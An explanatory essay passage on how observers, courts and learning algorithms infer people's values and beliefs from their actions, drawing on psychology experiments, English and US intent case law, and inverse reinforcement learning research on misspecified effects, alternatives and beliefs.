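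Nobody has direct experience of every effect, so observers also rely on general theories of how things work, and they may need little evidence to apply one. In the gap experiment, the babies saw a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter before the character made any jumps. That was enough for them to understand the gaps as dangerous, even though they had probably never seen anyone jump over a trench. Observers can apply a wrong theory just as easily. The observer on the footpath may never have seen this powder before, but believes that people who tip white powder beside a stream are poisoning it.

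Often the observer has heard or read what an action does. This is how the adults in the experiments with sweets knew what was in the bags. Testimony has an advantage over the other sources because it can be about the actor's beliefs as well as the world, like the boast that the river warden overheard. A label can also be evidence of what the actor believes, if the observer knows that the actor has read it.

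When none of this is available, people fall back on what is typical. Most adults know without being told that two colleagues would feel awkward biting into the same burrito and that a married couple would not. But what is typical varies from place to place. In some communities, people who hardly know each other share a dish, kiss on the cheek or discuss their salaries, and an observer from elsewhere could easily mistake these acts for signs of closeness.

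The observer's own views probably also influence their prior on what others want. Orhun and Urminsky (2013), cited by Jern and colleagues, found that people's attitudes to political candidates influenced how they judged other people's attitudes to the same candidates, even when those people had voted differently. An observer can thus assume both that the actor wants similar things and that the actor knows the same things. Psychologists call the second tendency the *curse of knowledge* when the observer knows more than the actor.

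### Which alternatives observers compare

Correspondent inference compares the chosen option with the rejected ones. Observers usually don't see the rejected options, so they have to think of them, and the values they infer depend on which options come to mind.

Jern and colleagues give an example in which three people all take the same sweet, X, but have different alternatives. Each sweet is worth either 1, with probability 0.6, or 2, with probability 0.4, so the expected value of X is 1.40 before anyone chooses. It rises to 1.51 if the person took X when A was the only alternative, and to 1.56 if B was available too. It stays at 1.40 if the person chose between two bags that both contained X.

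The inferred values also depend on how the observer divides up the alternatives. Suppose a commuter drives to work instead of taking a red bus. If the bus company paints half its buses blue and the observer counts red and blue buses as separate options, the softmax formula implies a stronger liking for driving, even though the commuter has turned down nothing new. Jern and colleagues point out that their model makes this mistake, a known weakness of the formula, and that models in which similar options share some of their randomness can avoid it.

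In most experiments on this kind of inference, the researchers choose the options and their drawbacks in advance. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose them instead. Psychologists use *inverse planning* to mean inferring someone's goals and circumstances from their actions, using a model of how people plan. They wanted to extend this method to everyday stories, in which the possible actions are open-ended.

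In one of their stories, two people at a food truck share a burrito by taking bites from it. This suggests that they are close. But if the truck is running out of food, or they have money for only one burrito, sharing may be the only way for both to eat, so it would reveal less about their relationship.

For each story, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the situation, the action and the question that participants had to answer. The language model typically proposed two to four other things the pair could have done. In separate queries, it rated every action for how fully it achieved the pair's goal, how much effort it took, and how much it exposed the two people to each other. The ratings then went into a utility function:

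U(a) = w₁ · d · g(a) − w₂ · effort(a) − w₃ · risk(a) · (1 − I)^γ

Here d is how much the pair want the outcome, and g(a) is how fully the action achieves it. The last term is discomfort, which depends on how exposing the action is and on the intimacy I of the relationship, from 0 (formal) to 1 (intimate). Discomfort falls to zero as I approaches 1, and γ determines how quickly. The three weights and γ are fitted to people's answers. The model then uses a softmax to assign probabilities to the short list of actions, and Bayes's rule to infer whatever the story left out.

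Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States. Participants read 16 stories in which two people either didn't share something, shared it carefully (such as by fetching a knife to cut a burrito), or shared it in a way that left them more exposed. Participants made judgments before and after learning what the pair had done, and the researchers analysed the change. In some experiments, participants knew the pair's relationship and judged how much the pair wanted the food. In others, they knew how much the pair wanted the food and judged the relationship. Two experiments replaced food with things like earbuds, a blanket or an unlocked phone.

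People adjusted for competing explanations much as the customer's observer did with the price. When the pair's relationship was formal, participants took sharing as stronger evidence that the two wanted the food, because they had to overcome more discomfort to share it. Participants took biting from the same burrito as weaker evidence of intimacy when the two were very hungry or a knife was hard to get. Without being told about knives, they also inferred that one was probably hard to get if two formal acquaintances had bitten from the same burrito.

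The model's predictions for stories outside the fitted set closely matched the average changes in people's judgments:

| Experiments | Correlation with people | Highest correlation the noise allows |
|---|---|---|
| Food, judging desire | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| Food, judging the relationship | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Other kinds of sharing | 0.988 | 0.996 |

Without the discomfort term, the model made almost the same prediction for every relationship. A version with only that term got the direction of people's intimacy judgments right but could not account for hunger or effort. Utility weights from the food experiments also carried over to the other stories, with a correlation of 0.977, which makes it less likely that the results are only about saliva.

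These correlations are very high partly because they compare averages over many people and all the stories, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals. They also come from a model that Chen and colleagues revised after seeing where the original fell short. The revised model gives more weight to alternatives that bear on the question when the pair's action is surprising. This is a plausible account of how people select alternatives, but it needs a test on new data.

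The study provides even less evidence about whether people think of the same alternatives as the language model. Chen and colleagues did not ask participants what else the pair could have done. Every version of the model used the same lists of alternatives, so the comparison shows only that the full utility function works best with these lists, not that people consider the same alternatives. The researchers acknowledge this and make no claim about how people come up with alternatives. They also instructed the language model to answer as a regular adult from the United States, so its answers about what is typical should suit American participants better than others.

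A short list of alternatives would explain how people manage the calculation. Working through everything an actor might have done is hard even for a computer, while comparing an action with three or four others is feasible. However, an observer who never thinks of the fish-safe weedkiller, or wrongly assumes that the shop stocks it, will misjudge the customer even if the rest of their reasoning is correct.

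### Consequences and intent in court

Criminal courts have to make the same inference, because many offences depend on what the defendant intended, which a jury can't observe. Judges in England and the United States long presumed that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts. This presumption assumes both that the defendant expected what most people would have expected and that the defendant wanted it.

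The House of Lords took the first of these very far in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960). Smith was driving a car with stolen goods in it when a police officer told him to stop. He accelerated with the officer clinging to the car, and the officer fell into the path of oncoming traffic and died. The Lords restored Smith's murder conviction, holding that the test was what an ordinary, responsible person would have foreseen as the natural and probable result, not what Smith himself had foreseen. In effect, the court assumed that he had a reasonable person's beliefs about consequences and did not allow the evidence to change that assumption.

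Parliament responded with section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, which requires a court or jury to decide from all the evidence whether someone intended or foresaw a result, drawing whatever inferences seem proper. It is not bound to infer intention or foresight only because the result was a natural and probable consequence of what the person did. The likelihood of the result is still part of the evidence, and often a large part, because most adults know what can happen to someone who falls from a moving car.

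The House of Lords later set out the reasoning in two steps. In *R v Hancock and Shankland* (1986), two striking miners had pushed concrete from a bridge onto a road, killing a taxi driver who was taking another miner to work. They said they had only meant to block the road or frighten the miner. Lord Scarman explained that the more probable a consequence is, the more likely the defendant foresaw it and, if the defendant did foresee it, the more likely the defendant also intended it. Either step can fail, because a defendant may not have foreseen what others would have, or may have foreseen it without wanting it, as the gardener foresaw the dead fish.

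In extreme cases, English law lets foresight take the place of desire. Under *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury may find that a defendant intended death or serious injury if the defendant knew that the act was virtually certain to cause it. A finding of intent therefore doesn't always mean that the defendant valued the outcome.

The burden of proof gave American courts a further reason to give up the presumption. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the defendant admitted killing a woman but denied doing so "purposely or knowingly", as the charge of deliberate homicide required. The trial judge told the jury that the law "presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". The Supreme Court unanimously found this instruction unconstitutional. Jurors could have taken it to mean that they had to find intent once they knew he had acted voluntarily, or that he had to disprove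 intent. The Constitution requires the state to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and intent was one of the elements.

In *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), the Court applied the same reasoning to an instruction that expressly allowed the defendant to rebut the presumption, because he still had the burden of disproving it. Judges may still tell jurors that they are free to infer intent from an act's likely consequences if the evidence as a whole persuades them.

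## When the observer is wrong about what an action does

In the murder cases, everyone agreed on what the act had done and disputed only what the defendant had foreseen or wanted. The observer on the footpath doesn't know what the powder does, although the actor knows exactly. Any mistake about an action's effects, its alternatives or its later results can lead the observer to misjudge what the actor wants.

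### Effects of the wrong size or sign

Suppose the observer visits the stream 20 times and sees the actor spread the powder on 13 of those visits. That matches the 65% rate of someone who wants the fish alive and knows what the powder does.

Each visit without powder cancels one visit with it, so the record amounts to six net sightings. The observer again assumes β = 3 and starts at a probability of 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds.

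| Attributed effect | Change per net sighting | Log-odds after 20 visits | Probability that the actor wants the fish dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 (mistaken) | +1.8 | −2.94 + 10.8 = 7.86 | 99.96% |
| −0.2 (correct) | −0.6 | −2.94 − 3.6 = −6.54 | 0.14% |

The mistaken observer is choosing between two wrong explanations, one that predicts powder on 86% of visits and one that predicts it on 14%. The real rate is 65%, which is closer to 86%. Bayes's rule only compares the explanations with each other, so the observer comes to favor the first. On average, each visit adds 1.8 × (0.65 − 0.35), or about 0.5, to the log-odds of that explanation, and by the hundredth visit the observer has practically no doubt that it is correct.

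Checking how well its chosen explanation fit the observed actions would have given the observer reason to doubt it. Someone who uses the powder 86% of the time has only a 1.6% chance of using it 13 times or fewer in 20 visits, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of using it 65 times or fewer in 100. An observer with a fixed consequence model never makes this check, but one that doubts its model might.

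An observer who is wrong only about the size of an action's effect will still infer correctly whether the person wants that effect, but may give bad advice. Suppose a parent pays £100 for a child's car seat, knowing that it lowers the chance of a serious injury by 1 in 10,000. The purchase shows that avoiding the injury is worth at least £1 million to the parent. An observer who thinks the seat lowers the chance by 1 in 1,000 would infer a minimum of only £100,000. If the observer took that minimum as the parent's actual figure, they would advise against paying £200 to lower the risk by a further 1 in 1,000, even though the parent would gladly pay it.

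Algorithms have the same problem when their transition function is wrong. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, point out that algorithms often can't learn an accurate one from the demonstrations, because experts mostly take sensible actions in desirable situations. If a driver never brakes hard on ice, for example, the demonstrations contain no data on what hard braking on ice does.

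An algorithm may also have an accurate model of a different machine from the one the expert used. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a self-driving car that learns from an expert driving a different car. They prove that the resulting loss in performance is at most proportional to the distance between the two transition functions. They also give a condition for whether any policy in the learner's car could reproduce how often the expert visited each state. If no policy could, the dynamics must differ, though they may also differ when one could.

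### An effect the observer overlooks

An observer can be right about every effect they consider and still leave one out. Suppose an action has two effects, Δ₁ and Δ₂, and the actor values the two outcomes at u₁ and u₂. The log-odds of acting are then β(Δ₁u₁ + Δ₂u₂). An observer who knows only about the first effect expects log-odds of βΔ₁û₁ and chooses û₁ to match the behaviour:

βΔ₁û₁ = β(Δ₁u₁ + Δ₂u₂)

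Dividing by βΔ₁ gives:

û₁ = u₁ + (Δ₂/Δ₁) · u₂

If an action affects two outcomes and the observer notices only one, the observer attributes the value of both to that one. Suppose a cyclist values money at 1 and exercise at 2, and cycling to work raises the chance of each by 0.5. An observer who overlooks exercise infers that the cyclist values money at 1 + (0.5/0.5) × 2 = 3, three times the true value.

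As long as the cyclist faces the same choice every morning, this observer predicts it perfectly. The mistake shows up only when the two effects come apart. With β = 1, the probabilities are:

| Choice | Effect on money | Effect on exercise | Actual probability | Observer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling, as usual | +0.5 | +0.5 | 82% | 82% |
| Cycling when the bus is free | 0 | +0.5 | 73% | 50% |
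| Borrowing an electric scooter | +0.5 | 0 | 62% | 82% |

A helpful machine that learned from this observer would recommend the scooter over the bicycle if the scooter saved even slightly more money, although the cyclist would lose the exercise, which they value more than the money.

Statisticians call this problem *omitted-variable bias*. Suppose wages depend on schooling and ability, and a regression leaves out ability. The coefficient for schooling then includes part of the effect of ability, because people with more ability tend to get more schooling. The bias equals the effect of ability on wages multiplied by how much ability tends to rise with each extra year of schooling. The ratio Δ₂/Δ₁ in the formula for û₁ corresponds to that second factor.

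The comparison with regression is not exact. Leaving out a variable that is unrelated to the others does not bias their coefficients in an ordinary linear regression, but in a softmax model it shrinks them towards zero, because the actor's choices look more random than they are. A regression also uses data from many people, including some with little schooling and a lot of ability. An observer who watches one person repeat one action sees no such variation.

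By the same formula, an overlooked effect reverses the sign of the inferred value when it matters more to the actor's choice than the known effect and favors the opposite choice, as the gardener's weeds did. Suppose the powder raises the chance of dying by 0.6 for the fish and by 0.9 for the weeds, and the gardener values dead weeds at +1 and dead fish at −1. An observer who overlooks the weeds then infers that the gardener values dead fish at −1 + (0.9/0.6) × 1 = +0.5.

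*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of error with real people. Twelve participants guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot could represent the cup's distance from the laptop and not its distance from a person.

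The robot's inference depended on where the person started. From one position, none of its hypotheses explained the demonstrations, and it assigned low confidence to all of them. From another, some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed far from the laptop, and the robot took these as strong evidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other participants took a short path that ignored the laptop. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot still slightly favored the laptop hypothesis, but with less confidence than when people really were avoiding the laptop. Varied demonstrations helped because the ratio between the two effects varied across them.

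This robot had an advantage over the observer at the stream because it estimated how well its hypotheses explained what people did. Bobu and colleagues also describe a robot without that estimate, which could represent only distance from the table. When a person pushed its arm to keep a mug upright, the robot attributed the pushes to a preference about that distance, and its movements started to oscillate. Even with the estimate, a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise. Bobu and colleagues warn that this is more likely when the robot has a richer set of hypotheses, because one of the wrong ones may fit the few examples it has.

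One remedy is to ask the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own measure of how reliably a person's demonstrations reflect it. When that measure is close to zero, any weight for the feature explains the demonstrations equally well, so the robot has to learn the weight in some other way. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts from the finding that robots can detect such features from statistical patterns in the teaching data, and examines how a robot should resolve the ambiguity. But it assumes the robot already has a list of candidate features. A robot with distance from the laptop on its list can ask how much the person cares about it, but it can't ask about distance from the body if nobody has told it about that feature.

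A loose parallel appears in *reward models*, which developers train on people's preferences to score a language model's answers. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), these models often give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are, and can also favour exclamation marks. The bias towards length may arise because longer answers tended to have something that people valued but the model failed to represent, though other causes could produce the same bias.

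### Options the observer misses or imagines

Even an observer who knows every effect of an action can misjudge a person's values by comparing the action with the wrong alternatives. Suppose a customer has to buy one of the two weedkillers a shop stocks. One raises the fish's chance of dying by 0.6 and the other by 0.9, and the customer buys the milder one. An observer who knows both options lowers the probability that the customer wants the fish dead from 5% to 2%. A second observer hasn't noticed the deadlier product and wrongly assumes that the shop also sells a harmless one. This observer raises the probability to 24% after the same purchase.

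Steinhardt and Evans describe the problem with imagined options in general terms in their 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An observer who wrongly thinks that somebody could have done something may conclude that the person places a high value on not doing it.

An option the actor never noticed has much the same effect on their choice as one that didn't exist. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. The shopper didn't see a cheaper packet on the shelf that contained more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two concludes that they prefer flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

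Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by how the options the observer thinks the actor had relate to the options the actor really had. They also sort them by whether the actor could have chosen the best option from the two sets combined, judged by the actor's own values.

They tested each class in simulation. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a 20 × 20 grid, where lava and each step reduced the reward and reaching the goal increased it. The person picked the best route from a limited set. A robot then inferred the person's reward function twice, once assuming the correct set and once assuming a wrong one, and planned its own route each time. *Regret* is the true reward that the robot lost by assuming the wrong set. It can be negative, because a wrong set sometimes happens to lead to a better route.

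| Class | Options the observer has in mind | Could the actor have chosen the best one? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real ones, plus imagined ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the real ones, plus imagined ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real ones, plus imagined ones | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some of the real ones, plus imagined ones | No | 2.06 |

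The classification leaves out cases in which the actor chooses something that isn't on the observer's list. The observer would see a choice it had thought impossible and know at once that its list was wrong.

Each class had 24 trials, six on each of four grids. The median regret was zero in every class, so in many cases the wrong set did not lead to a worse route. The average for B3 is high because of a few trials with very high regret, up to 24.7. The highest regret was 1.2 in A3 and 1.6 in B2.

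The errors also affected how confident the robot was. It tended to be overconfident in A1 and A3 and underconfident in A2 and B2. B3 showed no clear tendency, so the robot's confidence would not have revealed the most harmful errors.

Freedman and colleagues prove that, for A1 and A2 taken together, leaving out real options or adding imagined ones may cause no harm on average. Suppose the person would choose the same route from either of two sets of options. If the person really has the larger set and the robot assumes the smaller one, the robot gains or loses some amount compared with knowing the truth. Swapping the two sets exactly reverses that gain or loss, so the average regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely.

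The result is weaker than "harmless" suggests. An individual error in A1 or A2 can still make the robot do much worse. The proof also requires the two arrangements to be equally likely, which may not hold for real errors. If people overlook options more often than the robot does, the imagined options will outnumber the missing ones. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets of options are unrealistic.

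B3 is the most dangerous class because it is the only one in which the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the simulated person had two bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't know about the worse route and had imagined several others that were shorter and had less lava than the chosen one. It concluded that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible. Including the worse route on the list would have made the robot's error smaller, because the chosen route would no longer have been the worst option. The second observer in the weedkiller shop makes the same mistake as the robot.

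In another test, Freedman and colleagues gave the simulated person a more realistic bias. People may take the word "goal" to mean the end of the route, so this person considered only routes that finished there, and had to demonstrate a long one through lava. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered one other route, which avoided the lava altogether. That mistake alone led the robot to infer a badly wrong reward function, with a regret of 0.67.

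Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards giving the robot a long list of options, since this makes B3 less likely and A2 more likely. A longer list probably protects against the worst errors, but it is also more likely to include an attractive option that the actor never had, as happened with both the peanuts and the biased demonstrations. The designer may therefore be replacing a few very large errors with many moderate ones.

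### Means mistaken for ends

People often do unpleasant things because of what they will lead to much later. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who concludes that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of their actions correctly.

An observer who misses one effect of an action can mistake dislike for enjoyment. Suppose a person values a day of boredom at −1 and reaching a goal at 200. Each day of work is certain to bring boredom, but it also raises the chance of reaching the goal by 0.01. If the observer overlooks the effect on the goal, the formula for a missing effect gives an inferred value for boredom of −1 + (0.01/1) × 200 = +1.

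Someone who understands the goal could predict all 100 days, but only if they also know how the work leads to the goal. A few small mistakes about that could bring their accuracy below 99%. An algorithm that picks the explanation that best predicts actions would then pick the one that gets the person's values completely wrong.

The available data can make this worse. Companies often have short records of many people rather than a long record of each, so the algorithm's data may rarely include day 100. Even a long record can have systematic gaps. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a student whose online activity shows them reading course notes on most days but doesn't show the exam or the internship they get because of the result.

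They also consider the objection that, in real life, an observer sees much more than whether someone worked that day. A student who wants to pass an exam may concentrate on topics that are likely to come up, which somebody reading for pleasure would have no reason to do. The correct explanation should predict such details better, so the observer should eventually favor it, at least if the observer scores the predicted probabilities and not just whether the predictions are right.

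Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable but reply that similar expectations have proved wrong before. Linguists describe sentences as trees of phrases within phrases, so researchers expected language models built around such trees to predict text better than *n-gram* models, which look only at the last few words, but the simpler models did better. The tree structure mattered mainly in uncommon sentences, so getting it right hardly improved the overall score. Getting people's goals right could likewise hardly improve predictions if those goals affect the details of behaviour only occasionally.

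A small calculation supports the reply. A common way to score an explanation's predictions is to add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened. Suppose the "enjoys boring tasks" explanation gives 99% to boring work on each of the first 99 days and 1% to what happens on day 100. Its total is −5.6. An explanation based on the goal that gives 94% to the right action on each of the 100 days totals −6.2, which is worse, and it would need about 95% to score better. Whether finer detail would expose the error therefore depends on how well the observer understands the details. If that understanding is rough, an explanation based on the right goal can score worse than a confident explanation based on the wrong one.

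The historical comparison is weaker than it was in 2017, because the best predictors no longer ignore long-range structure. Today's language models still have no built-in grammatical trees, but they track connections across long passages, which n-gram models could not do, and they predict text far better. An algorithm could still ignore a person's goal when the data contain few situations where the goal makes a difference.

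This happens if someone offers the person a shortcut to the goal. The observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks expects them to carry on as before, but the person takes the shortcut. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions closely tied to what the person wants and concentrating on getting those right, rather than treating all 100 days alike.

An algorithm can also treat a means as an end when it learns from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Such algorithms usually assume that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that people also consider what each clip leads to. In one of its examples, each step has a reward of −1 and both clips are two steps long, so their total rewards are equal. But one clip follows the best route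 and the other leaves the actor four steps worse off than it could have been, so most people would presumably prefer the first.

An algorithm that attributes this preference to reward within the clip learns something else, the *optimal advantage*:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This is how far an action falls short of the best action available in that state, counting all its later consequences. The best action scores zero and worse ones score below zero. Knox and colleagues prove that treating these scores as rewards does not change which policies are optimal. Doing so also makes planning unnecessary, because the action with the highest score is always the best next step. This helps explain why these algorithms often work well despite the wrong assumption.

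Problems arise when the algorithm learns the scores only approximately, because the best action in some states may no longer score exactly zero. If the scores around a loop add up to more than zero, for example, a machine can score higher by going round it again than by finishing the task. The proof also assumes that the dynamics stay fixed. A* includes the effects that actions had when people gave their preferences, so the scores can become wrong when those effects change. A machine that had learned a high score for every step of the old route would have no special incentive to take a new short cut.

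It is therefore risky to infer values without knowing what causes what. But an observer who does know can learn more about an actor's values than the actor's behaviour directly shows. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) starts from the fact that people care about far more things than they ever get to act on. He has never met the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly wants, such as staying healthy.

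His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An IRL algorithm might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. This misrepresents her reasons, and it also leaves the algorithm unable to infer that she doesn't want the flu. As a remedy, de Font-Reaulx proposes to represent the value of an outcome o as its value for its own sake plus its impact on other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

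Each impact is Δ times u, where Δ is the change that one outcome, rather than an action, makes to the probability of another. Dead fish were valuable to the fishery owner in the same way, because they led to insurance money. If Miriam thinks that the vaccine lowers her chance of flu from 10% to 4%, and avoiding flu is worth 50 to her, then being vaccinated is worth 0.06 × 50 = 3. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

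An observer could use the same links to predict how people feel about things that have never happened, including new kinds of catastrophe. De Font-Reaulx concludes that the complexity of human values is a smaller obstacle to learning them than many researchers think. This partly addresses Steinhardt and Evans's worry, because an observer who knows that studying leads to passing exams has less reason to infer that people who study love boredom. But De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but no experiment, and his examples use links that nearly everyone knows.

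When the observer is wrong about what an action causes, the error spreads to inferences about other values. Someone who believes that the vaccine causes flu would conclude from Miriam's vaccination that she wants to be ill, and might predict that she will choose the seat next to a coughing colleague. If she moves away instead, the observer has good reason to reconsider what the vaccine does. An observer who cannot revise that belief has to explain both choices by attributing unusually complicated preferences to Miriam.

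## When the actor is wrong about what an action does

The river warden knows that the powder protects fish. A new actor wants the fish dead and has bought the powder believing it is poison (Δ = +0.6). The actor spreads it on nine of the first ten visits to the stream. This time the warden has not overheard a boast. She assumes that the actor knows what she knows, and therefore that the actor believes Δ = −0.2.

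If she starts with even odds and assumes β = 3, each visit with powder lowers the log-odds that the actor wants the fish dead by 0.6, and the one visit without it raises them by 0.6. The total change is −4.8, which leaves her wrongly 99.2% sure that the actor wants the fish alive. Even if she had started out 95% sure that the actor wanted the fish dead, the same ten visits would have lowered that probability to 14%.

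The record doesn't look odd to her either, because someone who wanted to protect the fish and knew what the powder did would use it on at least nine of ten visits about 8% of the time. If she lets u take any value, the ratio formula gives û = 1 × 0.6/(−0.2) = −3, so she thinks the poisoner is three times as fond of the fish as the person who was really looking after them. Her estimate of that fondness increases with how strong the poisoner believes the poison is.

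This mistake doesn't harm the fish, but the same error can be much more serious. A parent gives a feverish child a traditional remedy that makes the fever worse. A doctor who assumes the parent knows the remedy does this will conclude that the parent wants the child to be ill.

### Overestimating what other people know

People are prone to the warden's mistake, which Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) named in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. Their subjects knew what some companies had earned and were paid to predict the estimates of people who didn't know. The predictions were too close to the real earnings, although ignoring that information would have paid better. Trading in a market reduced the bias by about half.

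The psychologist Elizabeth Newton found a much larger gap in her 1990 dissertation. She asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table and predict whether a listener would recognise it. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to get about half the songs right, but the listeners identified 3 out of 120.

Birch and Bloom (2007) tested whether the curse of knowledge affects how adults reason about false beliefs. Their participants read about a girl who puts her violin in a container and leaves the room, after which her sister moves it. Participants who knew where the violin had ended up were somewhat more likely to expect the girl to look there, at least when the story gave her a plausible reason to. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the experiment several times and found a considerably smaller effect. So adults can reason about a false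 belief when a story spells it out, and the bias is probably stronger when nothing prompts them to consider one. None of these studies asked what somebody thought an action would do, but the bias probably affects those judgments too.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The warden could treat the actor's belief as a second unknown. She would then assign a probability to every combination of a value and a believed effect Δ_A:

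P(u, Δ_A | choices) ∝ P(u) · P(Δ_A) · ∏ P(choice | u, Δ_A)

Suppose she considers only two beliefs, the correct one (−0.2) and the poison one (+0.6), and still starts with even odds about what the actor wants. Her conclusion after the same ten visits now depends on how plausible she found the false belief beforehand.

| Prior probability that the actor thinks the powder is poison | Probability that the actor wants the fish alive |
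|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 94% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 16% |

Allowing a one-in-ten chance of a false belief is enough to turn near-certainty into serious doubt. The choices help a little to distinguish the two explanations, because a mistaken poisoner uses the powder on 86% of visits and a knowledgeable protector on 65%, and the observed nine in ten is closer to 86%. If the two beliefs had been equally strong, both explanations would have predicted the same behaviour, and only the priors could have distinguished them. The next section discusses this problem.

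Observers often have other evidence about an actor's beliefs, because they can see what the actor has been able to see. *Bayesian theory of mind* uses this evidence by modeling an actor whose beliefs depend on what they have seen and whose actions depend on their beliefs and desires. It then infers those beliefs and desires from the actions.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum introduced the best-known test of the idea in a 2011 conference paper, and Baker and colleagues extended it in 2017. In the test, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican truck sometimes park in the two spaces on campus. From the office door he can see the Korean truck in the nearer space, but a building hides the other space. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back, and buys Korean food.

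Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had preferred Lebanese to Korean, he would have stayed at the second. He must have thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building. An observer can therefore infer that he prefers something that never appears in the scene. An observer who assumed the man knew where all the trucks were could not explain the detour, which took effort and gained him nothing.

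Participants watched many such walks, then rated how much the student wanted each kind of food and what he had expected to find in the hidden space. The model's answers closely matched their average ratings, more closely for desires than for beliefs. A version that assumed the student had true beliefs from the start matched the ratings less well. This is good evidence that people can infer beliefs and desires together, though this task made it obvious that the student couldn't see through the building.

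Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, applied the approach to a longer puzzle. A player wants one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and has to find the right keys in closed boxes. In their model, the player chooses an action by its expected cost:

P(a | b, g) ∝ exp(−β · Q̂(b, a))

Here g is the goal and b is the player's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible location of the keys. Q̂ is the cost of reaching the goal after action a, averaged over those locations. When the player looks into a box, the model removes every possibility that conflicts with what was inside.

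In one example, the player walks away from box 1 and opens box 3, so the observer infers that the player expected a key in box 3. Box 3 turns out to be empty, and the player then passes box 2 on the way back to box 1, which shows that the player now thinks box 1 is more likely than box 2 to hold a key. Participants rated statements about the player's beliefs, including false beliefs, and the model's probabilities correlated highly with their ratings.

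The method takes a lot of computation because it checks every combination of goal, belief and state of the world. Ying and colleagues keep the number of beliefs finite by dividing the player's confidence into equal units and spreading them over the possible states. Even with only ten states and ten units, there are 92,378 beliefs to check for each goal.

Unlike the student and the player, who were wrong about where something was, the poisoner is wrong about what an action does. The same framework can handle both kinds of error if the warden treats "this powder is poison" as a hidden fact about the world, like the contents of a box, and asks whether the actor has seen anything that would reveal it.

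### Bets that reveal mistakes

Economists who rely on revealed preference usually assume that people choose correctly, so a choice based on a false belief looks to them like an unusual taste. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose a method for recovering beliefs and preferences from the same person's behaviour:

1. Find choices where it is obvious what the person wants, usually more money rather than less. These choices work as bets, so they reveal how likely the person thinks an event is.
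2. Compare those beliefs with the objective probabilities.
3. If they differ, find a theory of the mistake that also applies elsewhere, and use it to interpret choices where the person's wants are not obvious.

Their main example is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a fair coin is "due" to come up tails after a run of heads. Suppose someone has just seen six heads in a row and can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads wins $1 with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins $1 with probability 0.45. She bets on tails. If she cares only about her chance of winning the dollar, she must think the probability of tails is above 0.55. After six tails, she overestimates the probability of heads instead.

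Now suppose someone offers her fruit instead of money. After six heads, she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the other way round. After six tails, she prefers the reverse. If she knew the coin was fair, these preferences would make no sense, since both arrangements give her an equal chance of each fruit. But an observer who knows about her mistake can see that she always puts the blueberries on the side she thinks is due, and conclude that she likes blueberries more. Kőszegi and Rabin made up this example to explain their method.

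A defender of rational choice could reply that she enjoys betting on a change. That would explain the bets, but an observer could not then tell which fruit she prefers. Kőszegi and Rabin favour explaining the bets as a mistake, because the same mistake explains her behaviour in many settings. That seems right for coins, where the true probability is known and hardly anyone cares whether a coin lands tails. It is less clear when people might reasonably care about the event itself.

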